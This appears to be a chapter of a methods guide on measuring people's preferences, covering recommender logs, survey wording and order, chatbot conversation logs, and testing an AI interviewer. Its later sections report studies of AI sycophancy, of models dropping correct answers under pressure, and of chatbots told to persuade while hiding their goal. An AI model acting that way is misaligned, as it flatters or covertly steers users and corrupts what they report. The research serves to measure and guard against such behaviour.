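The simplest remedy is to show some items at random. If the music service picks jazz or folk by coin flip on 5% of 100,000 visits, it gets about 2,500 random showings of each, with known propensities. At click rates of 20% and 30%, the margin of error on the ten-point gap would be about 2.4 points. With 1,000 genres instead of two, the same visits would give each genre only five showings, so random exposure works best for comparing a few broad options.

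Random exposure shows what people would choose from a fair menu today, but not how the recommender has changed their preferences. To measure that change, the company needs a holdout group, a random set of users who never get the recommender. It should pick these users when they join, because the X experiment suggests that switching a system off later may not undo its effects. After a year, the company can give both groups the same random menu for a day. If 20% of ordinary users and 12% of the holdout group then click on jazz, the recommender has probably raised the share of users who choose jazz by eight percentage points.

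The comparison may need to run for a long time. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (2023) describes a test of podcast recommendations chosen for the listening they would lead to over time. In the eighth week, users who got them listened to podcasts 1.7% more than users who got recommendations based on the likelihood of an immediate listen. According to the paper, simple early measurements can severely underestimate long-term effects. Even long-running holdouts are imperfect, because their members talk to friends who use the recommender and hear music that artists made with it in mind. They also have to see something, such as a chronological list or an editor's picks, and that influences them too.

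A company that never set up a holdout can look for data from before the system arrived. For example, a city might have bus ticket sales from before it launched a journey planner. The planner can't have influenced those sales, but they can still mislead if, for example, fares have since risen or a new bus route has opened. Older data also doesn't show choices free of all influence, since radio stations chose what people heard long before recommenders did. Data from new users' first visits is more recent, but those users may have picked up tastes from a competitor.

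### When random exposure changes people

Showing someone an unexpected song is usually harmless, but a little extra exposure can have large effects if the system learns from the response. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a Chinese short-video platform that asked 28 celebrities to record clips telling viewers to go to sleep. For a week in 2022, the platform made these clips more likely to appear between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random tenth of its users. Each of these users got at most one boosted clip, and people on the platform see about 400 videos a day.

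Late-night use in that group rose by 14.75% during the campaign and was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week after it ended. The group's feeds also showed more videos about games and fewer about books. Luo and colleagues think the recommender had been showing some people too little celebrity content to detect that they liked it. A log can miss a preference in this way because people rarely choose what the system rarely shows them, and the system then has no data that would lead it to show more. The boosted clips broke that cycle, and the recommender adjusted people's feeds to match their responses.

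The random assignment makes it hard to doubt that the campaign had an effect, but the explanation for it is less certain. Celebrity videos gained only about 0.6% in feed share over the following weeks, while games gained almost 4%. Only about 16% of the group saw a clip because of the boost, so those people's late-night use would have had to rise by about 93% to account for the overall increase. That is a large effect for one short video, even with the recommender's help.

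Researchers can prevent this kind of loop by excluding the random showings, and people's responses to them, from the system's training data. That doesn't help when the material itself changes people. A randomly chosen gambling advert could restart an addiction, and a journey planner that randomly recommends a night bus might leave somebody stranded. In such cases random exposure is an intervention in people's lives, so researchers should review it like any other experiment, include only options that are safe for everyone, and use no more of it than they need for the estimate.

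### What people choose and what they say they want

Even if a menu were perfectly fair, its logs would record what people click, which often differs from what they say they want. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, collected the top ten tweets from the algorithmic and chronological feeds of 806 Twitter users, and asked them whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. Twitter's algorithm ranked tweets by how likely people were to react to or linger on them, and Twitter's own experiments had found that it kept people on the site longer. Yet users rated its tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the chronological ones, and rated its political tweets 0.18 lower.

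What users say they want is not necessarily a better guide than what they click on. When Milli and colleagues reordered the tweets by users' stated preferences, the feeds became less angry mainly because they contained fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the user's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, so a larger supply might have included polite tweets from the other side. Still, people on reflection want, in part, to hear less from those who disagree with them.

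For *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) interviewed 20 Americans aged 18 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but often picked unreliable sources in a mock feed. The participants blamed the gap on algorithms that favour engagement. When they built a feed for an imaginary person, they chose more reliable sources and considered the result more satisfying than a feed built for engagement. The study excluded the four people who showed no gap, so it can't show how common the gap is. People may also choose more reliable news for an imaginary person than they would read themselves.

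People's descriptions of what they want can also be too vague to use. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 400 people to describe their ideal Bluesky feed in writing. An AI system then interviewed some of them about details they had left out, such as how much sarcasm they would accept in a humorous feed. Of those interviewed, 48% preferred the feed built from the interview and 29% preferred the one built from their own description. A comparison group that revised its descriptions using similar instructions, without an interviewer, was split almost evenly. The experiment doesn't show whether the interview uncovered wishes people already had or helped create them by suggesting what a good feed would include.

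Recent evidence from a live platform suggests that users' stated wishes contain useful information that their clicks don't. *Shape Your Feed* (2026) describes a test lasting several months in which adult users in the United States and Canada could tap buttons to give feedback on their feeds. When the system reordered the feed in response, users reported less content that they disliked. When it offered the buttons without reordering the feed, people used them but their feeds didn't significantly improve.

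Which record to trust depends on the decision. If the city wants to forecast traffic after the charge begins, what residents do is better evidence than what they say they'll do. If it wants to know whether they would like to drive less, a log of their driving isn't enough, since someone may drive every day but wish they could take the bus.

### Summarising conversations without reading them

AI companies hold a newer kind of log, which records people's conversations with chatbots. These conversations contain requests, complaints and second thoughts in people's own words, and far more private information than a list of clicks. For years outsiders had to rely largely on what the companies chose to publish. In Guo's *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, the researcher Anka Reuel complains, "There is no independent source to corroborate it."

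Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (August 2026) reported on a pilot that let three outside groups design their own studies of Claude conversation logs. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The researchers wrote questions, such as what kind of guidance a person was asking for, and Claude answered them for every conversation. A tool called Anthropic Insights, formerly Clio, grouped similar answers into clusters, had Claude describe each cluster, and dropped any that contained too few people or conversations. The researchers received the descriptions and the counts but never saw the conversations.

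A Stanford group studied how people divide work with Claude. It found that people handed over consequential tasks in more than half of the conversations and set the direction in nearly three quarters. An Oxford group studied how people's feelings relate to Claude's behaviour. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, took Claude's estimates of how long coding tasks would take without AI and compared them with how long the tasks took with different models.

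Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) reports that privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify people from the results and failed, although they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. The company plans to require larger clusters. The pilot excluded business customers, and Anthropic removed or edited a few clusters, mostly to avoid publicising ways around its safeguards. The independent researchers were free to choose their questions and publish their conclusions, but they depended on the company's sample, its software and its model's judgement.

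That judgement is weakest on the kind of question researchers would ask in a preference study. Anthropic gives the example of asking Claude for each user's attitude to running. Claude will find one in every conversation, and might decide that someone who wants book recommendations dislikes running because they prefer to sit still. This resembles a non-attitude, except that Claude supplied the answer instead of the person. Giving Claude a "not applicable" option reduces the problem.

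Other errors make behaviour look worse than it was. The instructions for describing clusters slightly favour labels that make harm clear, and Claude tends to name a problem when asked to look for one. As a result, agreement with a user can be labelled "uncritical sycophancy". In an earlier check, about 3% of conversations didn't clearly fit the description of their cluster, but that check covered topics, not feelings or Claude's behaviour. Two runs on the same conversations will produce different clusters, so small differences in cluster size may mean nothing.

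Without access to the conversations, researchers can't easily spot such errors. They tested their questions beforehand on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, but people use chatbots more casually there, and some questions that worked on WildChat failed on Claude's data. Anthropic withheld one set of Oxford results because it suspected that a badly worded question had made them misleading. Independent records can sometimes be used to check what people did, but no such record exists for what they wanted or felt. In a study of coding sessions, Anthropic compared its classifier's labels with the software's own records, which showed code changes in more than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or changing code.

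### The model's part in the conversation

A chat log also records the model's influence on the person, because every message after the first responds partly to what the model has said. If a resident asks an AI assistant about getting to work and the assistant talks mostly about the driving charge, her next messages will probably be about the charge. A classifier that labels the conversation "concerned about the charge" has measured the assistant's choice of subject along with her concerns.

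In the Oxford group's early results, people tended to be more positive when Claude was warm and to push back when it refused or disagreed. Warmth may improve people's moods, or cheerful people may get warmer replies. The researchers can't tell which from the counts, because they didn't vary Claude's behaviour. Researchers can also search logs directly for signs of influence. According to the newsletter theslowai, an Anthropic study of 1.5 million conversations looked for signs that Claude was making people's decisions for them, and found the risk to be about eight times higher in personal matters such as relationships and health than in technical tasks.

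Propensity weighting is little help with chatbot logs. A music service chooses from a list, but a chatbot can write a practically unlimited number of replies, and the probability of any particular one is so small that the weights would be useless. A person's first message is better evidence because the model hasn't yet replied, though it still reflects what the person has learned from earlier chats about which requests work. For later messages, researchers could randomly vary one feature of the replies, such as whether the assistant ends with a suggestion, and compare what people ask for next. This would be an experiment on users and would need the same consent and care as any other.

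## Writing survey questions that do not suggest the answer

The city can't learn from behavioural logs what residents think of a charge nobody has paid yet, so it has to ask them. Whoever writes the questionnaire chooses the wording and order of the questions and the answers people can pick, including whether to offer "don't know". Survey researchers test these choices with split-sample experiments, in which random halves of a sample get different versions of a question.

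### Wording

Frankovic's *Forbid Or Allow?* describes an experiment that Donald Rugg published in 1941. Rugg asked half his sample whether the United States should "allow" public speeches against democracy, and the other half whether it should "forbid" them. In the first group, 75% would not allow the speeches, but in the second, only 54% would forbid them. "Forbid" sounds harsh and "allow" can sound like approval, so someone with no strong view can comfortably say no to either question. That person would be counted as opposing the speeches if asked about allowing them, but as supporting them if asked about forbidding them.

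Calling the same thing by a different name can change people's answers even more. In 2014, 62% of Americans said the country spent too little on "assistance to the poor", but only 19% said so about "welfare", according to AP-NORC (2020). The word "welfare" may remind people of waste or of recipients they consider undeserving.

But these effects don't always appear. In a 1989 experiment about a speech by an admitted communist, 34% said they would forbid it when asked one version of the question, and 35% said they would not allow it when asked the other. A 2024 YouGov survey of 1,105 Americans found no significant difference between "welfare" and "government assistance". However, its questions were mostly about recipients and how well the programmes work, and neither wording mentioned "the poor". It's hard to predict from reading two versions of a question whether people will answer them differently.

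Adding a fact to a question is riskier than swapping a word. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* reports that in January 2003, 68% of Americans favoured military action in Iraq to end Saddam Hussein's rule, but 43% did when the question added that US forces might suffer thousands of casualties. The longer question makes one consideration much more prominent than the rest, though it isn't necessarily more biased, since casualties were a real possibility.

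### Answer options

After the 2008 presidential election, Pew Research Center asked Americans which issue had mattered most to their vote. Of the people who chose from a list of five issues, 58% picked the economy, compared with 35% of those who answered in their own words. Only 8% of the first group gave an answer that wasn't on the list, compared with 43% of the second. The list reminded people of the economy and also showed them what kind of answer the researchers wanted.

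A question with a list of answers is not neutral, but neither is an open question, which favours whatever comes to mind quickly. A sensible compromise is to ask a small group the open question first and build the list from their answers.

The order of the options also affects answers. People tend to pick options near the top of a list on a screen and the last ones they hear on the phone. Shuffling the list for each person spreads this bias evenly but doesn't remove it. If 6% of residents always pick the first of five options, shuffling gives each option an average of 1.2 percentage points from them, even an option nobody wants. Shuffling a scale from "strongly support" to "strongly oppose" would confuse people, but the city can reverse it for half the sample.

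### Room for "don't know"

In the 1978 General Social Survey, a large American study, 4.7% of people said they didn't know where they stood on a scale from liberal to conservative. When interviewers offered "don't know" as an answer, 22.4% chose it. *Nonattitudes* (Smith, 1981) reports this result and a Cincinnati study in which 33% of people took sides on a law that didn't exist.

People asked about a policy that doesn't exist seem to draw on their political views rather than invent an opinion at random. *Fictitious issues revisited* (Sturgis and Smith, 2010) found that British respondents guessed what an imaginary policy was about and answered in line with their party loyalties. Those who said they were interested in politics were more likely to do this. Such answers can look like real opinions because they fit the respondents' other beliefs.

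Many survey organisations still leave out a "don't know" option, because earlier research suggested that it gives people with opinions an excuse not to think. Elkjær and Wlezien (2024), in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, tested this with 4,810 Americans and eight policy questions. People offered the option chose it or skipped the question 15% of the time. The others could also skip questions, but did so only 10 times in 19,240. An online survey therefore can't rely on a "skip" button to find people without an opinion.

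Offering a "don't know" option reduced average support for the policies from 67.3% to 58.8% of everyone asked. Among those who gave an opinion, the balance moved by only about one point, which could be chance. The effect was larger for people who knew little about politics. They split almost evenly on whether to keep the federal estate tax when the option was missing, but when it was offered, only 39% of those who gave an opinion wanted to keep the tax. Leaving out "don't know" can therefore distort comparisons between groups even when it barely changes the overall balance.

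Fewer people choose the middle of a scale when they can say they have no opinion. In a Pew Research Center experiment in the United States, the share with "some confidence" in India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, fell by 14 percentage points when people could say they had never heard of him, and the share with "not too much confidence" fell by 17. The shares with a lot of confidence or none hardly changed. Without that option, a moderate answer may therefore come from someone with no opinion.

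A "don't know" answer doesn't always mean that someone has no opinion. Smith estimates that a third to a half of these answers come from people who are torn between the two sides. In *How Explicit "I Don't Know" Options Affect Survey Responses*, Ghassim found that people in ten countries used the option more as questions got harder, which is consistent with both not knowing and wanting to avoid effort. The city could offer "I haven't thought about this" and "I can see both sides" as separate answers. It would lose the opinions of some people in a hurry, but that seems better than counting guesses as support.

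### Question order

In 1948, 37% of Americans said that the United States should let in Communist reporters. The figure was 73% among people who had first said whether a Communist country should let in American reporters. Stark, Silber and colleagues (2018), in *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures*, attribute this kind of effect to a norm of evenhandedness. People who have claimed a right for their own side feel they should grant it to the other.

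Stark and colleagues ran a similar experiment in several countries, asking whether businesses and labour unions should be able to fund political campaigns. In the United States, Canada, the Netherlands and Britain, people were more willing to allow union contributions. Support for business contributions there rose by about four to six points when the union question came first. In Germany, Norway and Sweden, where people judged the two much more alike, the order had no clear effect. A question order that is harmless in one country may therefore bias answers in another, even with a perfect translation.

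The simplest protection is to ask the most important question first. If the city has four important questions and 3,200 respondents, it can randomly choose which question each person answers first, and so get 800 answers to each from people who haven't yet seen the others. Open questions should usually come before closed ones on the same subject, since people tend to repeat ideas from questions they have just answered.

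### Changing the question in a driving game

The wording of a question can also affect what an AI system learns from human feedback. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) had people compare short paths in a driving game. Participants first learned that the vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin, and gains 50 for reaching the goal, so the researchers knew what rewards participants were supposed to have in mind.

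People can still compare paths in different ways. Suppose the goal is five moves away. Path A goes three moves in the wrong direction and collects two coins, while path B goes three moves towards the goal. One way to compare them is by partial return, the points earned along the path. A earns −3 + 2 = −1 and B earns −3. An algorithm that assumes people compare paths this way predicts that they will choose A with probability

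1 / (1 + e^−(−1 − (−3))) = 1 / (1 + e^−2) = 0.88

People could also judge a path by its regret, which is how far the best score still possible after it falls below the score from the best possible play. After B, the player can still finish with the best possible score of 45, so B's regret is 0. A leaves the player eight moves from the goal and able to finish with at most 41 points, so its regret is 4. If people judge by regret, the probability that they choose A is 1 / (1 + e^4), or about 0.02. If the algorithm assumes they judge by partial return instead, it could conclude that they dislike coins.

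When people don't choose the way an algorithm assumes they do, researchers usually change the assumption. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead tried to change how people choose. They showed some participants each path's partial return or regret, without telling them to use it. They trained others to calculate one of these figures and choose by it. For a third set, they changed only the question. The control group was asked "Which path do you prefer?", and the others were asked either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

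| Change | People per group | Towards partial return | Towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the figure | 39–43 | Significant | Significant |
| Training | 10 | Significant | Significant |
| Training, then choosing in a different game | 10 | Significant | No meaningful effect |
| Changing only the question | 9 | Significant but small | Not significant |

The researchers suspect that calculating regret and then learning a new game tired participants. Their untrained choices were also closer to regret, which left less room for improvement.

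In a further experiment, the game had tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random place, so a good decision could turn out badly. The question about decision-making again had no significant effect. Another group saw the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?", written to focus people on how each path turned out, including luck. It didn't significantly move choices in that direction, but it did move them significantly towards regret. The researchers study question wording, yet they couldn't reliably predict the effects of their own questions.

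These results are tentative because each group had only nine or ten people. They may also be less certain than they look, because the tests appear to treat each choice as a separate observation even though one person's choices tend to be similar. The changes usually helped the algorithm learn rewards that led to good driving, but training people to use partial return made it do worse.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues want to change how people express a reward without changing the reward. This makes sense in the game, because the researchers supplied the reward and can check whether the algorithm recovers it. In a survey about the driving charge, nobody knows the right answer beforehand. Asking "Which plan has better immediate outcomes?" would probably favour a plan with a low charge over one that pays for night buses in three years. The question is legitimate if the city wants to know about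 immediate outcomes, but reporting the answers as the plan residents prefer would distort them. Showing one figure beside each plan, such as its yearly cost to drivers, could also skew the answers, even if the figure is accurate.

### Questions that affect how people judge a proposal

Answering a question can also change how people judge what they see next. AI assistants increasingly ask clarifying questions before recommending something. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (*Is That Clear?*, 2026) had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing a flat or a smart lock. Half answered two questions about their preferences before each recommendation, and the other half got the recommendation straight away. Each person saw three recommendations, two of which broke one of the requirements listed on the screen.

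People who had answered questions accepted 60% of the recommendations unchanged, compared with 46% in the other group. They also spent less time reviewing them, an average of 55 seconds compared with 81. The assistant had used their answers, so better recommendations might explain some of this. But they were also more likely to accept recommendations that contained a mistake (52% compared with 39%).

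Each recommendation covered three parts of a decision, and the assistant had asked about only two of them. In the smart lock task, for example, it might ask whether people wanted to install the lock themselves, then respect their choice but propose a delivery date that missed the installation deadline. When the mistake was in a part the assistant had asked about, people accepted 60% of recommendations and pointed out the mistake in 23% of cases. When it was in the part the assistant had not asked about, they accepted 43% and pointed out the mistake in 37%.

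Zheng and colleagues offer two explanations. People may feel that part of a decision is settled once they have discussed it, or they may look less critically at text that reflects their own choice. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the assistant followed people's answers in the parts it had asked about and picked an option at random for the rest. Participants felt better understood after answering questions, but they didn't report significantly more trust in the assistant.

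The city should therefore be careful if its questionnaire ends by asking residents to approve a proposed scheme. Residents who have just answered questions about bus times may approve a scheme that mentions buses and not notice that the charge starts at 5 a.m. To find out how much the earlier questions affect approval, the city could show the same scheme to a random group that hasn't answered them.

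### When an AI writes the questions

A language model learns how people have written about a subject, including what they tend to take for granted. If many of the articles it learned from discuss how driving charges harm shops, it may write "How worried are you about the effect on local shops?" That question assumes there is an effect and that residents should worry about it. Asking the same model for ten versions may not help much, because all ten can make the same assumptions.

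A model can also adapt a question's wording to each respondent, but this can create false differences between groups. Suppose it asks shopkeepers about a "driving tax" and cyclists about a "clean air charge", and the second name raises support by nine points. The results would show a nine-point gap even if the two groups agreed completely. Varying the wording at random avoids this because every group gets the same mix of versions. The city also needs to save the exact text each person saw. If it wants to compare this year's answers with next year's, it needs to keep the wording fixed, because an updated model could phrase the questions differently and make it look as if public opinion had changed.

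Translation creates similar problems. A model can produce a questionnaire in forty languages within minutes, but "charge" might be translated as a word closer to "tax" in one language and to "fine" in another. Translating the text back into English may not reveal this, since both words could come back as "charge". It's better to have fluent speakers compare the versions, and to randomly assign bilingual residents to answer in one language or the other. A difference between the two groups' answers could come from the translation or from what people associate with each language, but either would affect a comparison between language communities.

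### Testing several versions

The city should begin with drafts from several sources, such as two unrelated models, a survey specialist, a supporter of the charge and an opponent. Reviewers from both sides should then separately list what each question assumes, because people rarely notice assumptions they share. For example, "How much should drivers pay?" assumes that they should pay something, and "Do you support this fair way to fund buses?" assumes that the charge is fair. In a simple version of this process, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-5 draft 54 clarifying questions, and two researchers independently rated them before the team kept the best 18.

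The next step is to give each remaining version to a different random group. NORC's *An Alternative Approach to Testing Survey Questions* (2024) describes running such experiments on drafts when a pilot study or long interviews about how people understand the questions would cost too much. A split sample can show that two versions produce different answers but not why, so a few interviews are still useful.

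Researchers can also keep several versions of a question in the final survey. The General Social Survey has tested different wordings of its spending questions since 1984, when it gave each of three versions to a random third of the sample (Smith, 2006). The city should publish the result for each version and treat the spread between the results as part of the uncertainty.

### Why averaging two wordings isn't enough

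Suppose the city tests two questions, each on 800 randomly chosen residents. Wording A is "Should the city charge people to drive into the centre?" Wording B adds "to reduce air pollution". Support is 52% under A and 61% under B.

For a share p of n people, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The margin of error is ±3.5 points for A and ±3.4 for B. The nine-point gap between them has a margin of ±4.8, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

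It's tempting to report the average, 56.5%. With all 1,600 answers its margin is only ±2.4, so it looks more precise than either result. But that margin covers only the chance involved in picking residents. Let N be support under a perfectly neutral wording, and let a and b be the amounts by which wordings A and B shift it. Then

N + a = 52 and N + b = 61

so the average is N + (a + b)/2. It equals N only if the two wordings push equally hard in opposite directions. The experiment shows that b is nine points more than a, but it can't show what either one is.

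| Shift from A | Shift from B | Neutral support | Error in the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4.5 | +4.5 | 56.5% | 0 |
| 0 | +9 | 52% | +4.5 |
| +4 | +13 | 48% | +8.5 |
| −13 | −4 | 65% | −8.5 |

All four rows fit the data equally well, although in one of them most residents don't support the charge. Surveying 80,000 people per wording would reduce the margin of error on each result to about 0.3 points, but the gap between wordings would remain, and we still couldn't tell which row is right. Adding more wordings helps only if they don't mostly lean the same way. A third version that mentioned children's health and got 64% would raise the average to 59% without bringing it any closer to neutral.

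There may be no neutral wording. Wording A looks fairer because B gives a reason to support the charge and none to oppose it, but some residents may read A as a plan to raise money. The city should report both results, with a combined range of roughly 49% to 64% including sampling error, and say that mentioning air pollution raised support by about nine points. If it wants to forecast a referendum, it should use the wording on the ballot.

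## Testing the interviewer model for sycophancy and persuasion

An AI interviewer writes most of its questions during the conversation, so the city can't try each one on a random sample first, as it can with survey questions. The city should instead test the model before the first real interview, because the same model will talk to every participant and the city can't undo any influence the model has on them.

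The test should check for sycophancy and persuasion, both of which can result from training a model on people's approval. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, praise or mirror the person it is talking to, which rewards the view they already have. Persuasion moves the person towards a different view. Suppose supporters of the driving charge start at 7 out of 10 and an equal number of opponents start at 3. A sycophantic interviewer tells everyone they have made a good point, and the two groups finish at 8 and 2. A persuasive interviewer keeps bringing up childhood asthma, and they finish at 7.5 and 3.5. Average support rises from 5 to 5.5 with the persuasive interviewer but stays at 5 with the sycophantic one, so a city that looked only at the average would miss that sycophancy had made residents look more divided than they were.

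### How researchers measure sycophancy

According to *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), a chatbot will probably say yes if you ask whether films are getting longer, and also if you ask whether they are getting shorter. The simplest tests check for this kind of agreement. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses a benchmark in which the user states an opinion, and the model's score is the share of its replies that mirror that opinion.

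A high sycophancy score can be misleading, because the model might give the same opinion to anyone. Testers can check this by asking the question again without stating a view, or by stating the opposite view in a separate conversation. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) took the second approach. The model it tested agreed 90% of the time that books are better than films and disagreed about as often with the reverse, so it favoured books whichever side the user took. On seven other topics, including cats versus dogs and tea versus coffee, it agreed with the user's side 93.2% of the time on average, whichever side that was. It accepted false claims about hard facts less than 6% of the time. Preference interviews are mostly about opinions, where this model was much more willing to agree with either side.

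Other tests measure whether a model abandons its answer when the user objects. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) tested this on two small open models. When their first answer was right, they switched to a wrong one 41.8% and 43.1% of the time. When it was wrong, the same kinds of objection led them to the right answer only 12.5% and 14.0% of the time. The objections that worked best on one model were among the least effective on the other.

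Models sometimes change an answer without any pressure, so a good test needs a control without the user's objection. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, ran about 760,000 replays of short exchanges with eleven leading models and matched each one with a copy that left out the objection. Some objections asserted the opposite answer, while others only questioned the model's answer. The models' rankings on the two kinds of objection were almost unrelated, so a model that keeps its answer when a user contradicts it may still change it when asked "Are you sure?" Some models worked through the problem again and corrected themselves, while others dropped a correct answer without showing any reasoning. A single score for how often a model changes its answer doesn't distinguish between these behaviours.

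If an interviewer summarises a woman's view of the charge and she says that isn't what she meant, it should accept the correction. But if she insists that the charge applies on Sundays, when it doesn't, the interviewer shouldn't agree. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes a test, SycoDrift, that labels how valid each user's claim is, how much is at stake and how open the question is, so that graders can tell reasonable agreement from sycophancy.

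Long conversations seem to make the problem worse. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026), three models agreed with a user's wrong opinion more often when the user stated it over several rounds than when the user stated it once. In a twenty-minute interview, a resident may express the same opinion ten times, so a test with one question and one reply probably underestimates how sycophantic the interviewer will be.

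Models can also flatter people without agreeing with any particular claim. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, call this social sycophancy. They gave eleven models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum users had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average.

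Several of those models are now old, but it isn't clear that newer ones are much better. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, compared 102 models from 17 companies and found no trend towards more sycophancy over time. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 is markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gives slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. That would be a fault in an interviewer too, since people may back away from an opinion or stop talking after a dismissive reply.

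### What sycophantic replies do to people

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. Brief political conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while chatbots that challenged people had the opposite effect. The sycophantic chatbots made attitudes more extreme by presenting one-sided facts. Their validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. This is mildly reassuring for a city whose interviewer praises people but gives them no facts.

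Cheng and colleagues had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. Those who talked to a sycophantic version felt about 25% more in the right than those who talked to a non-sycophantic one, and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also report in the 2025 preprint that the sycophantic version was less likely to mention the other person or their point of view. An interviewer could have a similar effect if it asked a driver only about his own journey and never about his neighbours.

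These results are harder to interpret because the comparison chatbot may also affect people. If it declines to take someone's side, they may feel less in the right, which would widen the gap between the groups even if the sycophantic chatbot had no effect. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) therefore compares a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one that presents several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing, and tests a challenging one separately.

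Conlon and Schwardmann gave 1,500 people ten decisions each, from a set of thirty that included investing money, sharing it with a stranger and supporting public policies. People first said which way they were leaning. Some then decided without chatting, while others first talked to an ordinary chatbot or to one instructed to be more sycophantic. The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the person's leaning. Even so, compared with not chatting, talking to it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Most of the 249 researchers in a separate survey had predicted the reverse. The more sycophantic chatbot brought people together less, but didn't leave them significantly further apart than people who hadn't chatted.

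Conlon and Schwardmann think that people learned something from the chatbot despite its bias, partly because they expected it to be biased. That may be good for someone seeking advice, but in a preference study, a change of 0.22 standard deviations in either direction is a measurement effect. It's also unclear whether an interviewer would bring people's views closer together in the same way, since it isn't supposed to supply information.

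Participants are unlikely to notice that an interviewer is sycophantic. Rathje and colleagues found that people considered sycophantic chatbots unbiased and disagreeable ones highly biased. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people rated an objective chatbot 3.66 out of 5 for respect, compared with 4.47 for a strongly sycophantic one. Their ratings of the ordinary version didn't differ significantly from those of the sycophantic versions. The city therefore can't rely on asking "Did the interviewer seem fair?" at the end of the interview. A neutral interviewer may also get somewhat worse reviews, although people talked to the objective chatbot for about as many rounds as to the others.

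### How far a persuasive chatbot can move people

Most experiments on AI persuasion use a chatbot instructed to change people's minds. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, found that long conversations full of information were the most effective at changing political attitudes. The British disclosure experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used the most effective prompt from that research, which told the model to persuade with facts and evidence and to hide its goal. The shift of about 13 points in that experiment took only two to six turns, but the researchers had picked issues on which earlier participants had been easy to persuade.

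A chatbot can also persuade people while behaving much like a good interviewer, so a patient, sympathetic manner doesn't guarantee neutrality. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, told a chatbot to listen actively, show understanding, build rapport and adapt to what people said. The aim was to increase support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees that states charge their own residents. On a five-point scale, people who talked to the chatbot were 0.363 points more supportive of immigrants' access to such benefits than people who watched an unrelated video. Five weeks later, the difference was still 0.206 points. A three-minute video of a teacher arguing for the same policy worked about as well as the chatbot.

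A smaller experiment suggests that chatbots can change moral judgments too. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people rated the immorality of acts such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. A chatbot then tried to lower ratings above 5 on the nine-point scale and raise ratings below 5. When it tried to raise ratings, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 two weeks later, when 47 people returned. When it tried to lower them, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.1, and was 7.0 two weeks later. Ratings of acts that people hadn't discussed in moral terms barely changed.

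A weakness of this design is that unusually high and low ratings tend to drift towards the middle when people rate again, and the chatbot always pushed in that direction. The undiscussed acts had an average rating near the middle, so their upward and downward drift could have cancelled out. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out drift as the explanation. Participants rated the persuasive and neutral chatbots as similarly likeable and convincing. The researchers conclude from this that participants didn't notice the influence, but someone can notice that a chatbot is arguing a case and still like it.

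### Eight weeks of hidden arguments

These experiments don't show how much a chatbot changes people's minds when they use it for their own purposes. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a general-purpose assistant and had 3,160 Americans use it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, one randomly chosen group had a version that argued against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other groups had an ordinary version, and at the end one of them also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

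The eight weeks of hidden arguments moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. If support for a payment of $1,500 a month counts as a vote in a referendum, the hidden arguments shifted the result by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

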